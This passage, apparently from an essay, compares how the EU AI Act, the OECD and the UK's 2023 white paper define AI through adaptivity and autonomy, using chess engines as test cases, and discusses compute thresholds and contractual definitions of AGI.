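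The British government's white paper of March 2023, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, defined AI by its adaptivity and autonomy, but it didn't use "adaptive" in Wang's sense. It described AI systems as adaptive because they are trained, "once or continually", and can end up making inferences that their programmers never planned. The chess network counts as adaptive because it was trained once, and as autonomous because it chooses its moves without human control. Wang's meaning would have excluded the network and any language model that keeps nothing from one session to the next, leaving a large gap in a policy on AI.

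| Text | Role of adaptation | Chess network, training ended | Sunfish, hard-coded |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act with 2025 guidelines | Optional after release | Covered | Not covered |
| OECD, 2023 | Varies in degree | Covered | Unclear |
| UK white paper, 2023 | Essential, but earlier training is enough | Covered | Probably not covered |

The Commission's guidelines exclude some systems that rely on traditional rules of thumb, such as a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores the positions with a fixed formula. Sunfish, the 111-line chess engine, works in much this way. Under the OECD's wording, whether Sunfish qualifies as AI depends on whether such a search counts as inferring. Under the British wording, it does not qualify because nobody trained it. Neither chess program learns after its release, so the boundary between them depends on whether they learned beforehand.

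Regulators have therefore ended up close to the LessWrong author's original position, in which adaptivity belongs to the process that makes a tool and the tool itself may be fixed. This makes sense for their purpose, because much of the reason for regulating a trained system is that it can behave in ways its makers didn't foresee, whether or not it is still learning. The EU definition isn't limited to trained systems, however, since it also covers some that reason from knowledge people have written down. The guidelines don't bind the courts, which could read the definition differently.

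Adaptation matters more once the AI Act covers a system. Providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release have to guard against feedback loops. For example, a hiring program that learns from its own past choices could become steadily more biased, which a fixed program can't do in the same way. The Act also lets providers plan in advance for the changes that learning will bring, so that a system doesn't need a new assessment each time it learns within the approved limits.

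The Act also refers to performance. It defines a "general-purpose AI model" as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, which is similar to Legg and Hutter's sentence. Providers of the most capable of these models have extra duties. When officials decide which models those are, they may consider how many tasks a model can do without further training and how well it can learn new ones, among other factors. The simplest test, however, is whether training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, in which case the Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. The amount of computation measures neither performance nor adaptation, but a company can calculate it, unlike Υ.

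Some contracts, however, have depended on what counts as general intelligence. Fletcher and Khan report that under Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, a declaration of AGI had legal consequences for Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. They also cite leaked documents that tied AGI to $100 billion in profits. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, Elon Musk argued that GPT-4 had already reached a form of AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A frozen model could meet that standard if enough of the work required no lasting memory, and it could certainly earn $100 billion in profits, but the profits would not make it intelligent under Wang's definition.
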